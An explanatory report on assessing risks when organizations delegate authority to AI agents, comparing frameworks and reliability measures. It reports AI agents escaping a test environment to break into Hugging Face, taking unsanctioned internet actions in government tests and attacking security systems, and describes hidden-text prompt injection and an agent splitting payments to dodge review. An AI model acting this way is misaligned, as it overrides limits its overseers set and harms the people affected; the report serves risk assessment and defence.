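# Assessing the Risks of Authority Delegated to AI Agents

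## Delegated authority and what a risk assessment asks

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and uses tools to act, over several steps, towards a goal someone has set. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer customers, release software, issue refunds and sort applications. An organization that lets an agent do these things on its behalf delegates authority to it, somewhat as it does to an employee. A risk assessment is an attempt to work out beforehand what harm could follow, how likely and how bad it would be, and who would suffer it. The organization should use the assessment to decide how much authority to give the agent.

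The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two leading developers' definitions. OpenAI emphasizes that agents accomplish tasks independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own processes and use of tools. An assessor needs to know both whom the system acts for, as in OpenAI's definition, and who chooses the steps, as in Anthropic's.

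### From a model's output to an act of the organization

A language model by itself produces only text. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent for a refund. The software around the model gives it the customer's message, its instructions and a list of tools, which are functions in other programs, such as one that looks up orders and one that sends money. The model outputs a request to use a tool, with the order number and the amount filled in. The software checks the request against the agent's permissions and, if they allow it, runs the tool with credentials issued by the shop. The payment system finds the credentials valid and sends the money, whether or not the reasoning behind the request was sound. The software then returns the result to the model, which outputs the next step.

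If a chatbot had produced the same text, "refund $80", a clerk would have read it before anything happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recommending an action and executing it as different responsibilities because permission to act directly removes an opportunity for review and can change the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences. According to a law-firm note on the legal site Mondaq, the practical question then changes from whether an output is acceptable to what the system may do on the organization's behalf, and under what conditions.

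The organization cannot avoid responsibility for the refund by blaming the software. In October 2026, four British regulators stated jointly that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organization deploying it, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The deployer, here the shop, puts the agent to work and grants it authority, while the developer, which may be another company, builds the model or the agent. In a white paper covered in IDM's *Directors Cannot Rely On Automation as a Legal Defence*, the Governance Institute of Australia says boards should treat deploying an agent as a decision to delegate, not as a purchase of technology.

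Permissions that are safe for an employee may not be safe for an agent. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that organizations tolerate wide human discretion because employees are also constrained by supervision, separation of duties, professional obligations and the prospect of dismissal. An employee with the password and the formal right to make a payment may still hold back because something looks wrong. Some of these safeguards can be built into software (separation of duties can become a required second approval), but the prospect of dismissal does not deter an agent, and the organization cannot assume that it will notice an exceptional case and stop.

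### Authority, autonomy and capability

Delegated authority is the set of actions an organization permits an agent to take on its behalf, and the limits on those actions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorizing agents, compares delegation to a contract, which must specify who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes. Autonomy is the extent to which the agent decides how and when to act without a person's involvement. Capability is what the agent is technically able to do, permitted or not.

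Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) offers a useful illustration of the difference between authority and autonomy. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary guide for organizations that deploy agents, reached version 1.5 in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. It separates an agent's *action-space*, the range of actions open to it given its tools and the permissions on them, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Consider one software-engineering agent, adapted from IMDA's illustration, under two sets of permissions:

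- It may search and read any file to diagnose a fault, without asking anyone, but it may not change files or reach outside systems.
- It may browse the web and read and modify files, but a person must approve each step.

The diagnosing agent has little authority and considerable autonomy, while the agent with the other permissions has much more authority and hardly any autonomy. Its capability is the same in both cases because the underlying model is the same. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent can consult its user before every action, and an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day without supervision.

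IMDA's vocabulary is less helpful on capability, because it uses "authority" and "capabilities" as alternative names for action-space, although an agent can be able to do things it has no authority to do. If the rule against changing files exists only in the agent's instructions, and its credentials still let it write to them, the agent can break the rule. IMDA recognizes this danger in its advice, which favors access controls that stop the agent from calling a tool over prompts that tell it not to. An assessor who reads only the written policy would miss the difference between authority and capability. So would one who assumes that an agent confined to advice is harmless, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, a system can also have its effect by influencing the person who holds the right to decide.

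An agent may be able and permitted to take an action that the organization should no longer allow. Shajari's example is a trading agent approved under assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption can make those assumptions false even though the model, tools and credentials stay the same.

### An invented claims agent

In this invented example, a health insurer deploys a claims agent that reads medical files, approves or refuses 200,000 claims a year, pays up to $2,000 without review and writes to patients. The insurer is the deployer. The patients are affected persons, meaning anyone the agent's actions affect who did not choose to use it. The $2,000 limit restricts what the agent can pay without review, but not how much a patient can lose if it refuses a claim.

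The claims agent has much more authority than most British financial firms report giving their agents. In a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Legal 500. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The claims agent does two of those three things, so it illustrates where delegation may be heading more than common practice.

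### Likelihood and severity

Risk combines likelihood with severity. Likelihood is the probability that a given harm occurs over a stated period or number of tasks. Severity is how bad the harm is if it occurs, counting both its intensity and the number of people or systems it reaches. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

expected harm = likelihood × severity

IMDA defines risk more loosely, as a function of likelihood and impact (its word for severity), without specifying the function. Multiplying likelihood by severity also requires a single unit for severity, which is hard to find when one harm is a lost payment and another is a lost diagnosis.

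The likelihood of an error depends heavily on the period it covers. If, for illustration, the claims agent decides one claim in a thousand wrongly and its errors are independent, the likelihood of error on a single claim is 0.1%. With claims spread evenly over the year, about 548 a day, the likelihood of at least one error on a given day is 1 − 0.999^548, or about 42%. Over a year, at least one error is nearly certain, and the expected number of wrong decisions is 200. A manager's view of the agent will therefore depend greatly on which of these figures they hear.

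IMDA lists five factors that affect severity and five that affect likelihood, each with a contrasting pair of cases.

| Factor | Affects | Lower-risk case | Higher-risk case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | Severity | Summarizes internal meetings | Executes financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Severity | Sees only public information | Needs customers' personal data |
| Access to external systems | Severity | Has only sandboxed or internal tools | Sends data to outside services, which it could leak to or overload |
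| Scope of actions | Severity | Reads a database, or has a few set tools | Writes to the database, or can operate any user interface |
| Reversibility of actions | Severity | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the organization |
| Level of autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Uses its own judgment at every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy to outside requests |
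| Access to external systems | Likelihood | Uses a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | Reads untrusted material on the web |
| Outside provider or operator | Likelihood | Runs in-house, with full visibility | Comes from a vendor that discloses little |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Works alone through a sequence | Interacts with other agents and hands work to them |

Access to external systems appears twice because it affects both the likelihood and the severity of failure. It raises the likelihood because an attacker's text can reach the agent, and the severity because the agent can leak data or disrupt someone else's service. Reversibility is how far, how soon and at what cost an action and its real effects can be undone, so it covers more than the data the agent changed. IMDA observes that a modification may be hard to reverse once it triggers later obligations, as when the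 agent enters into a contract.

Autonomy can affect the severity of harm as well as its likelihood, but IMDA places it under likelihood alone because a freer agent is less predictable. IMDA also warns that agents can act too fast for oversight to prevent harm, and an error that nobody interrupts will usually do more damage as well as being more likely. A larger omission is that none of the factors covers how many people the agent's decisions affect. On these factors, an insurer's agent deciding 200 claims a year and one deciding 200,000 could receive the same rating. IMDA calls its list non-exhaustive and gives no weights or scales, leaving each deployer to add what is missing and do its own scoring (the framework includes the example of a company, Dayos, that did so).

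### Where a failure comes from and what harm it does

Agents fail because the model errs, because someone attacks the system, or because people designed it badly. These causes need to be distinguished from harms, since any of them can lead to the same harm and each can lead to several. Suppose the claims agent refuses a valid claim for surgery. The model may have misread the medical file, someone may have hidden instructions in a document the agent read (indirect prompt injection), or the insurer's staff may have loaded last year's coverage rules. The patient receives the same letter in each case. A misread file could also lead to a payment the insurer did not owe, a letter disclosing a diagnosis to the wrong person, or a delay in treatment.

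A deployer that knows the source of a failure knows what to repair and can better estimate how often the failure will recur. This knowledge is little help in predicting how bad the result will be, which depends largely on what the agent had permission to access or change. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asks organizations to consider what would happen if an agent misunderstood its task, exceeded its scope or was manipulated. The agency warns that with excessive privileges or poor design, a single failure could quickly become a serious incident. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* covers a stronger warning, in joint guidance from agencies in five countries, that lapses in managing privileges can change the impact of the same buggy agent "from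 minor to catastrophic".

IMDA also separates the sources of risk from the types of risk, and it names five types: erroneous actions, unauthorized actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. But "erroneous" and "unauthorized" describe how an action went wrong, whereas a breach or a disruption happens to someone, and the list does not sort any of the types by who is affected. An assessment needs to classify risks by the harm and by who bears it.

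### Seven kinds of harm and who bears them

Legal harm is liability for what the agent did, in the form of damages, penalties or a contract the organization must honour. Reputational harm is the loss of trust among customers, partners or the public. Both fall mainly on the deployer. Financial harm is money lost, wrongly paid or wrongly withheld. It falls on the insurer if the claims agent overpays and on the patient if it underpays.

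Affected persons bear most of the other harms. Safety harm is injury, illness or death, and a claims agent can contribute to it if a refusal delays treatment. Privacy harm is the exposure or misuse of information about a person, and it affects the patient whose file leaks even if the insurer also pays to clean up. Civil-rights harm is unequal treatment because of a characteristic such as race, sex or disability, or the loss of a right to challenge a decision. It affects both individuals and the groups they belong to. Systemic harm is failure that spreads across organizations or strikes many of them at once, and society bears it, including people who have no dealings with any of the deployers. In the AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a Bank of England forum noted that shared dependencies could produce correlated failures within and between firms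 even where their AI models differ.

Advice written for businesses tends to start with risks to the business. Mondaq's *AI Agents*, a typical example, discusses legal, reputational, operational and cybersecurity risks "for your business". These risks are real, but an assessment confined to them can count a harm as a gain. If the claims agent wrongly refuses $1,500 for a scan, the insurer keeps the $1,500, and an assessment of the insurer's losses alone would record the error as a saving. The patient has to pay the $1,500 or go without the scan, and an illness that the scan would have caught may cost far more.

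Claims and complaints shift some of patients' losses to the insurer, but an assessor has no reason to expect them to shift all of those losses, so counting only the insurer's losses is not enough. It would be enough if every wronged patient noticed the error, contested it and recovered in full, but a patient who believes the refusal letter does none of these things. Patients who go to court may not recover their losses either, as IDM reports that liability for what agents do remains untested in Australian courts.

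Some risk remains after the deployer has added safeguards, and someone must accept or refuse this residual risk. IMDA leaves the organization to judge whether it is tolerable. That is an ordinary business judgment when the insurer is risking its own money. But if the remaining risk is that a patient's treatment will be delayed, the insurer is accepting a risk to someone else, and the assessment should name the patient's loss separately before anyone signs it.

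## Capability risk and consequence risk

Capability risk is risk judged from what the agent can do, including things nobody authorized. Consequence risk is risk judged from what the agent's actions would cause, and to whom, in the setting where the organization uses it. For the insurer's claims agent, one capability question is whether it could find a way to pay out more than $2,000 without review. One consequence question is what happens to a patient whose valid claim it refuses.

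Neither "capability risk" nor "consequence risk" has a settled usage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that writers on risk criteria use their terms inconsistently or leave them unclear. It also notes that OpenAI used "risk thresholds" for limits defined by what its models can do. "Capability" causes the most confusion. Developers usually use it to mean a model's skill, while GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, uses it to mean the actions a system can carry out with its tools. Some arguments about capability hold for one of these meanings but not the other.

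### Starting from what the system can do

The developers of the most advanced models rely on capability thresholds, which are abilities they have decided in advance will require stronger safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples, but objects that they cover what developers must do as capability rises and very little about who may obtain that capability downstream.

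OpenAI applied its highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, for the first time in September 2026. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI explains that a model need only give meaningful assistance with complex intrusions to reach the level below, High.

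OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company judged that GPT-6 Astra meets the threshold. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits. Because earlier exposure to the material could have inflated that score, OpenAI built a second test from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently, and Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then examined Astra's work against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. A model that meets the threshold needs safeguards against malicious users and against its own unauthorized actions.

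None of this evidence concerns a particular deployment. Astra has the same rating whether a company uses it to draft letters or to test a power station's network, and the rating doesn't help estimate how much a wrongly refused claim would harm a patient. The safeguards can affect even deployers with no interest in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), they may wrongly flag legitimate work as misuse, including long-running agent tasks, and flagged tasks sent through OpenAI's API will stop. An insurer would have to consider what happens to patients if its agent stopped halfway through a batch of claims.

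GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability framework, described in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), is for organizations that build or deploy agents. Its unit of analysis is the capability, an action the system can carry out autonomously with its tools and resources. The framework lists capabilities rather than tools because many tools do the same thing and one tool can do many things. Its 13 capabilities fall into three groups: cognitive (such as planning), interaction (such as business transactions and official communication) and operational (such as running code and managing files).

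The assessor identifies a system's capabilities and looks up the associated risks in a register, along with those from the system's components and design. The assessor then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Impact depends on the domain, the use, the sensitivity of the data and how critical the system is, so the framework starts from capability but bases much of the rating on consequences. Risks that reach the organization's chosen minimum on both scales require safeguards.

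Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical systems. A research agent that searches the web and writes reports has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 remain after scoring. A coding agent that builds and deploys simple web apps has 48, of which 25 remain. The coding agent has more capabilities, but its owner also set a lower minimum for likelihood (3, compared with 4 for the research agent), so the difference in remaining risks does not reflect capability alone. Scores also depend on the setting. Khoo and colleagues gave the risk that the coding agent deletes database tables or files an impact of 3 because the agent deploys apps only to a staging environment, where no customer uses them. If the database held customers' live records, the same capability would presumably have scored higher.

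### Starting from the use

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems largely by what people use them for. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and lists others as high-risk, including screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems have extra duties, and some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. A modest model that ranks job applicants can therefore count as high-risk while a much more capable model that plans a canteen's menus does not.

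Classification by use is easy to apply when the high-risk list includes the use, but the claims agent shows how much the result depends on the list's wording. For private health insurance, the list includes risk assessment and pricing, which concern whom to insure and what to charge, but not refusing claims. If a public authority used a similar agent to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, the list would cover it, even though a refusal by either agent could do a patient the same harm.

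A system's legal class also cannot replace an estimate of its risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that the boundaries between classes are not risk thresholds, because the Act does not define them by likelihood and severity. The provider of a high-risk system considers those later, when it has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For general-purpose models, which have no single use, the Act instead uses training compute as a rough proxy for capability and presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

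### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, directly sets how much risk is too much. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule limiting how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage. Other industries have long used such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

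Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, so it cannot single out a capability that turns out to be harmless. It can also use the same units for different dangers. A developer that sets separate capability thresholds for persuasion and autonomy, for example, may unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other. Committing to a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it has estimated is acceptable. They add that developers setting capability thresholds had mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and had neglected how likely that was. This can make the thresholds too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have strengthened its defenses.

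The risk is hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, experts have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail, and no one holds all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. A firm risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

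They were writing about developers deciding whether to train or release a general-purpose model that anyone might use for anything. The insurer, as a deployer, knows how many claims its agent decides and how much money is at stake, and it can have staff recheck a sample of refusals. It can therefore estimate the harm from common errors far better than a developer can estimate the harm from releasing a model. It has no such advantage with rare events. A year of correctly handled claims is little evidence of whether the agent could get past its limits, so for that the insurer has to rely on evidence about capability, as developers do.

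### ExxonMobil's two scales

ExxonMobil combines both kinds of assessment in one procedure. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, July 2026) rates an agent on one scale for what it can do and on another for what the company allows it to do.

| Level | Capability (C): the agent can | Allowed autonomy (A): the agent may |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognize patterns or reason simply, and return results when called | Perform a single bounded task when a person calls it |
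| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete tasks that people define | Carry out multi-step work under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse each action or some other mitigation |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, without approval of each step, even where actions are irreversible |
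| 5 | Run whole operations for long periods, monitoring and adapting | Act under policies that people set in advance, without routine intervention |

Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which limits its autonomy, so an agent rated C3 can go no higher than A3. They then ask whether the risk at a given autonomy level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions, who is accountable and what mitigations exist. If the risk is unacceptable, they consider a lower level. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the company should not deploy the system without redesigning it. Deciding whether the risk is acceptable is the difficult part, and the procedure uses ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaire for this, so another company would have to supply its own.

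Zheng and colleagues describe two deployed systems, each running one level below its ceiling. The C4/A3 system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent passes requests to four specialized agents, each rated C3 on its own. Given a request to "find and fix data gaps", together they can locate a gap, diagnose its cause and start a repair job, which makes the whole system C4. ExxonMobil does not run it at A4 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that other systems depend on, or lower its quality without anyone noticing. The company considers A3 acceptable because staff can check the results against independent data and reverse the repairs, though supervision is still needed to notice errors.

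The C3/A2 system helps oil and gas well engineers, who have about 20,000 field reports to review each year. It can query databases, read equipment drawings and calculate the size of equipment a well needs. It could work at A3, but ExxonMobil restricts it to advice. Engineers have no independent record to check its conclusions against, and interpreting them often takes an engineer's experience. Nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once a crew has installed it down a well, and a mistake could also endanger staff.

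The less capable system has less authority, but ExxonMobil held both systems below their ceilings because of what a mistake would do and whether anyone could catch or reverse it, not because of limited capability. Zheng and colleagues present the two deployments as a demonstration that the framework manages risk effectively, but they give no error or incident figures. The deployments show only that a large company can apply the framework and reach sensible-looking decisions with it.

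ExxonMobil and OpenAI treat high capability in opposite ways. On ExxonMobil's scales, a more capable agent is eligible for more autonomy because it is more likely to do the job properly. OpenAI places tighter restrictions on a more capable model because it could do more damage if it or its user did something wrong. Both can be right about the same agent, because upgrading its model may reduce ordinary mistakes and also make it better able to do things it has no authority to do.

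### The argument that permissions are enough

A manager responsible for the claims agent might doubt that capability needs assessing at all. The argument would run as follows:

1. An agent can do harm only through actions it can take.
2. Permissions fix which actions it can take.
3. Therefore, an assessor needs to examine only the permitted actions.

The conclusion is attractive because permissions are a list that someone can read, while capabilities are open-ended. It also follows from the premises. The claim that harm comes only through actions is hard to dispute, as long as writing a persuasive letter counts as an action, but the claim that permissions determine what an agent can do needs testing.

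In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the abilities of some of its most advanced models in what it called "a highly isolated environment". *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (Geo News, 2026) reports that an agent left that environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in pursuit of its goal in the test. An assessor who had considered only permitted actions would have treated the test as confined to a closed environment and would not have listed Hugging Face among those it could affect.

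Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, went wrong in a different way. AISI ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its misuse filters disabled. Scientific American explains that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and found no evidence of harm to anyone. The agents took these actions using access they had been given, without breaking out of anything.

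These cases undermine the premise about permissions in different ways. A limit failed at OpenAI, while the technical limits at the institute held but were too coarse to rule out the unsanctioned actions. Ordinary business permissions can also be too coarse. If the insurer's software checks only that each payment is below $2,000, the claims agent could settle a $4,500 claim in three payments of $1,500 without a person reviewing it.

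A defender of the argument can reply that enforcement failed in both cases. OpenAI should have sealed its environment better, and the institute should have allowed access only to the sites the challenge required. On this view, a limit counts only if the software enforces it, and once engineers repair the enforcement, the assessor can go back to examining permitted actions. OpenAI's account offers some support for this reply, since the company believes, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards it then had on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

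The reply saves the argument only if enforcement holds, which depends partly on capability. An environment that reliably contains a weak model may not contain one that can find unknown flaws in well-defended software, the ability OpenAI's Critical threshold describes. OpenAI now sets its containment according to capability. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reserves the company's strictest security for work involving Astra or cybersecurity models, and requires monitoring of all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessor who wants to examine only permitted actions therefore has to assess capability first, to find out whether the permissions can be relied on.

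Capability is only part of the risk, because an agent that can get past a limit may not try. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether models given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol made such attempts in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions. Astra, though more capable, made none. The institute's runs cannot show how much of the difference between models came from ability and how much from inclination. Deployers may also need to check older models. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, told reporters that his firm's agents already achieved results like those in the Hugging Face breach without the latest models.

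The two kinds of assessment supply different parts of one sum:

expected harm = expected harm within the limits + (probability that the limits fail × expected harm if they fail)

Suppose the claims agent pays from an account holding $5 million, and a failure of the limits would empty it. If the probability of failure is one in a million a year, the insurer should add $5 a year to its expected loss. If it is one in a hundred, the insurer should add $50,000. A new model could raise the probability even if no one changes a permission. The $5 million does not depend on the model, and the insurer could reduce it by keeping less money in the account. Anyone who argues that permissions are enough is treating the probability of failure as zero. That is a reasonable approximation for an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but a poor one for an agent with internet access and the skill to attack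 other systems.

### Knight Capital and the opposite view

Even if a capable agent can defeat its permissions, simple systems may also need close scrutiny, because risk does not depend on capability alone. Khoo and colleagues come close to saying that it does when they describe systems with more capabilities as inherently riskier.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, is a counterexample. On August 1, 2012, the firm introduced new trading software, which a technician had failed to install on one of eight servers. Customer orders that reached this server triggered a disused function, which kept sending orders to the market because it didn't register that the customers' orders had already been filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the system sent millions of orders while processing 212 from customers, and traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. Knight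 lost over $460 million.

The software had authority to trade in Knight's name at high speed, with no effective limit on the total. It did not need to break into anything, because the market treated its orders as Knight's own. It could not plan, learn or reason about what it was doing, so a test of its intelligence would have given no cause for concern.

Someone who believes that capability sets the risk could answer that Knight's software was capable in the sense that it could buy and sell billions of dollars' worth of shares. This is correct under GovTech's definition, which includes carrying out business transactions among its 13 capabilities, so an assessor using the framework would have had a reason to examine the software. But "capability" then refers to the access Knight gave the software, and the view no longer justifies examining simple systems less closely. If capability means skill,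 as it does in developers' thresholds, Knight's loss refutes the claim that low capability means low risk.

The case gives a deployer reason to examine the authority of every automated system it runs, including those too simple for anyone to call an agent. It was a single accident involving conventional software, and it does not show how often simple systems cause large losses. It also does not refute the weaker claim that skill adds to risk.

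### Contents, assessors and expiry

A capability assessment should cover what the agent can do with and without its safeguards, what its tools and credentials would let it reach beyond its authority, and whether its limits have held in tests with an equally capable agent. It has to cover the whole system, because several agents working together, as in ExxonMobil's data system, can do more than any of them alone. It also has to be specific to the task. Holmström (2026) warns in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* that AI performance varies sharply between tasks that look alike, so success at one step of a process is weak evidence about the next. An agent that reads invoices accurately may still misread a medical file.

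The developer is best placed to test the model because it can test before release and with safeguards disabled. Outside bodies such as the UK institute can repeat some of that work. But neither has the insurer's tools, credentials and instructions, so the insurer's own technical staff, or testers it hires, must examine the finished agent.

A consequence assessment should list the actions the agent could take, including those it could take if its limits failed. For each action, the assessor should work out who would suffer, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether anyone could detect and reverse it in time. Only the deployer knows enough about the setting to do most of this. Holmström would make the manager of the process responsible. Under his proposal, technical staff would supply evidence about capability; legal, risk, compliance, security and audit staff would review the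 terms of the agent's authority; and a senior business owner would approve its level of autonomy. He does not include the people the agent's decisions affect. The insurer should consult patients too, because they know better than its staff how a refusal or a month's delay affects them.

The two assessments go out of date for different reasons. A capability assessment expires when the model, tools or instructions change, and sometimes when testers learn more. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It designated Astra Critical 25 days later, after further tests. A deployer that reviews capability once a year could learn of such a change many months late.

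A consequence assessment can become outdated even if the agent stays the same, for example when the insurer raises the payment limit, extends the agent to a new group of patients or stops rechecking refusals. Holmström proposes that the organization review an agent's authority after changes in policy or data, after incidents, and when staff begin to override the agent noticeably more or less often. The developer will not hear about most of these changes. The insurer may also not hear when the developer changes the model, so its contract should require the developer to notify it, and it should repeat its own tests after each notice.

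## How likely an agent is to err or exceed its authority

An assessor who asks how often the claims agent will go wrong has three different events to estimate:

- a mistake within its authority, such as refusing a valid claim that it has permission to decide
- an act beyond its authority, such as splitting a $4,500 payment into three to avoid review
- an act that an attacker induces through content the agent reads, such as paying a false claim because of text hidden in an invoice

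The agent can make a mistake on any claim, so the insurer can estimate its error rate by rechecking a random sample of decisions. Acts beyond its authority are harder to sample because they tend to occur when a limit would keep the agent from reaching its goal. A thousand routine claims may include no such situation, in which case a clean record on them is weak evidence that the agent stays within its limits.

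The attacker in the invoice example uses prompt injection, which means placing text in content the agent will read so that the model follows it as an instruction. A claimant might add a line of white text to a PDF invoice stating that the insurer has already approved payment in full. The insurer's software extracts all the text and passes it to the model along with the insurer's own instructions. The model receives both as one stream of words and cannot reliably tell which words carry authority. If it requests the payment and the amount is under $2,000, the permission check will pass. The agent has then acted within its authority, but the insurer should count the event as an attack, because how often such events happen depends on how many people try.

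Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a hidden instruction works 1% of the time and attackers submit 300 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The agent's error rate on honest claims can't be used to estimate this probability, and neither can most reliability scores. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) deliberately exclude attacks from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the fullest treatment of the subject so far.

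### One success and repeated success

An average success rate doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Suppose an insurer tests two agents, and each decides 90% of claims correctly. Agent A is always right about the same 90% of claims and always wrong about the other 10%, however often the insurer reruns them. Agent B has a 90% chance of being right about any claim on any run.

Researchers use two measures to tell such agents apart. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For agent B and five independent attempts:

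pass@5 = 1 − 0.1^5 = 99.999%

pass^5 = 0.9^5 ≈ 59%

For agent A, both figures are 90%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run an agent five times and keep the version that works. It also fits an attacker, who needs only one success. The insurer sends out the agent's first decision and needs similar claims to get similar decisions, so pass^k is closer to what it should measure.

Real agents are a mixture of A and B. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

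Rabanser and colleagues score this property as outcome consistency. A task on which the agent succeeds with frequency p scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Agent A scores 1, agent B scores 0.64, and an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so a high score does not imply good performance. Whether consistency is desirable depends partly on who is affected. The insurer can find agent A's blind spots and send those claims to staff. Until it does, a patient whose claim agent A wrongly refuses will be refused again if they resubmit it, whereas agent B would approve nine in ten such claims on resubmission.

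Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each task in a subset of 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Outcome consistency remained low throughout, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, tolerance of changed conditions and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

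Two of their other results bear on the claims agent. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors, but many did worse when a request was reworded but kept its meaning. Patients word their claims differently, so a test set that the insurer's staff wrote in one style could make the agent look more reliable than it is. The models' stated confidence also came to match their average success more closely, but on GAIA it became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An insurer that planned to send only low-confidence claims to staff would first need to check on its own claims that the agent's confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones.

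### Longer tasks and higher standards

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, shows how much shorter tasks must be when an organization demands more reliability from an agent. METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve of success against the time a human expert needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. Time horizons measure the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended.

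GPT-5's 50% horizon, published in August 2025, was 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report relayed by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cut the task length by a factor of 5.5.

A claims department would want a success rate far above 80%. On METR's curve, the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time the task doubles in length. Going from 50% to 80% success raises the log-odds by 1.39, and going from 50% to 99% raises them by 4.60, which is 3.3 times as much. GPT-5's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon by a factor of 5.5, so its 99% horizon is shorter by a factor of 5.5^3.3, or roughly 280, which makes it about half a minute.

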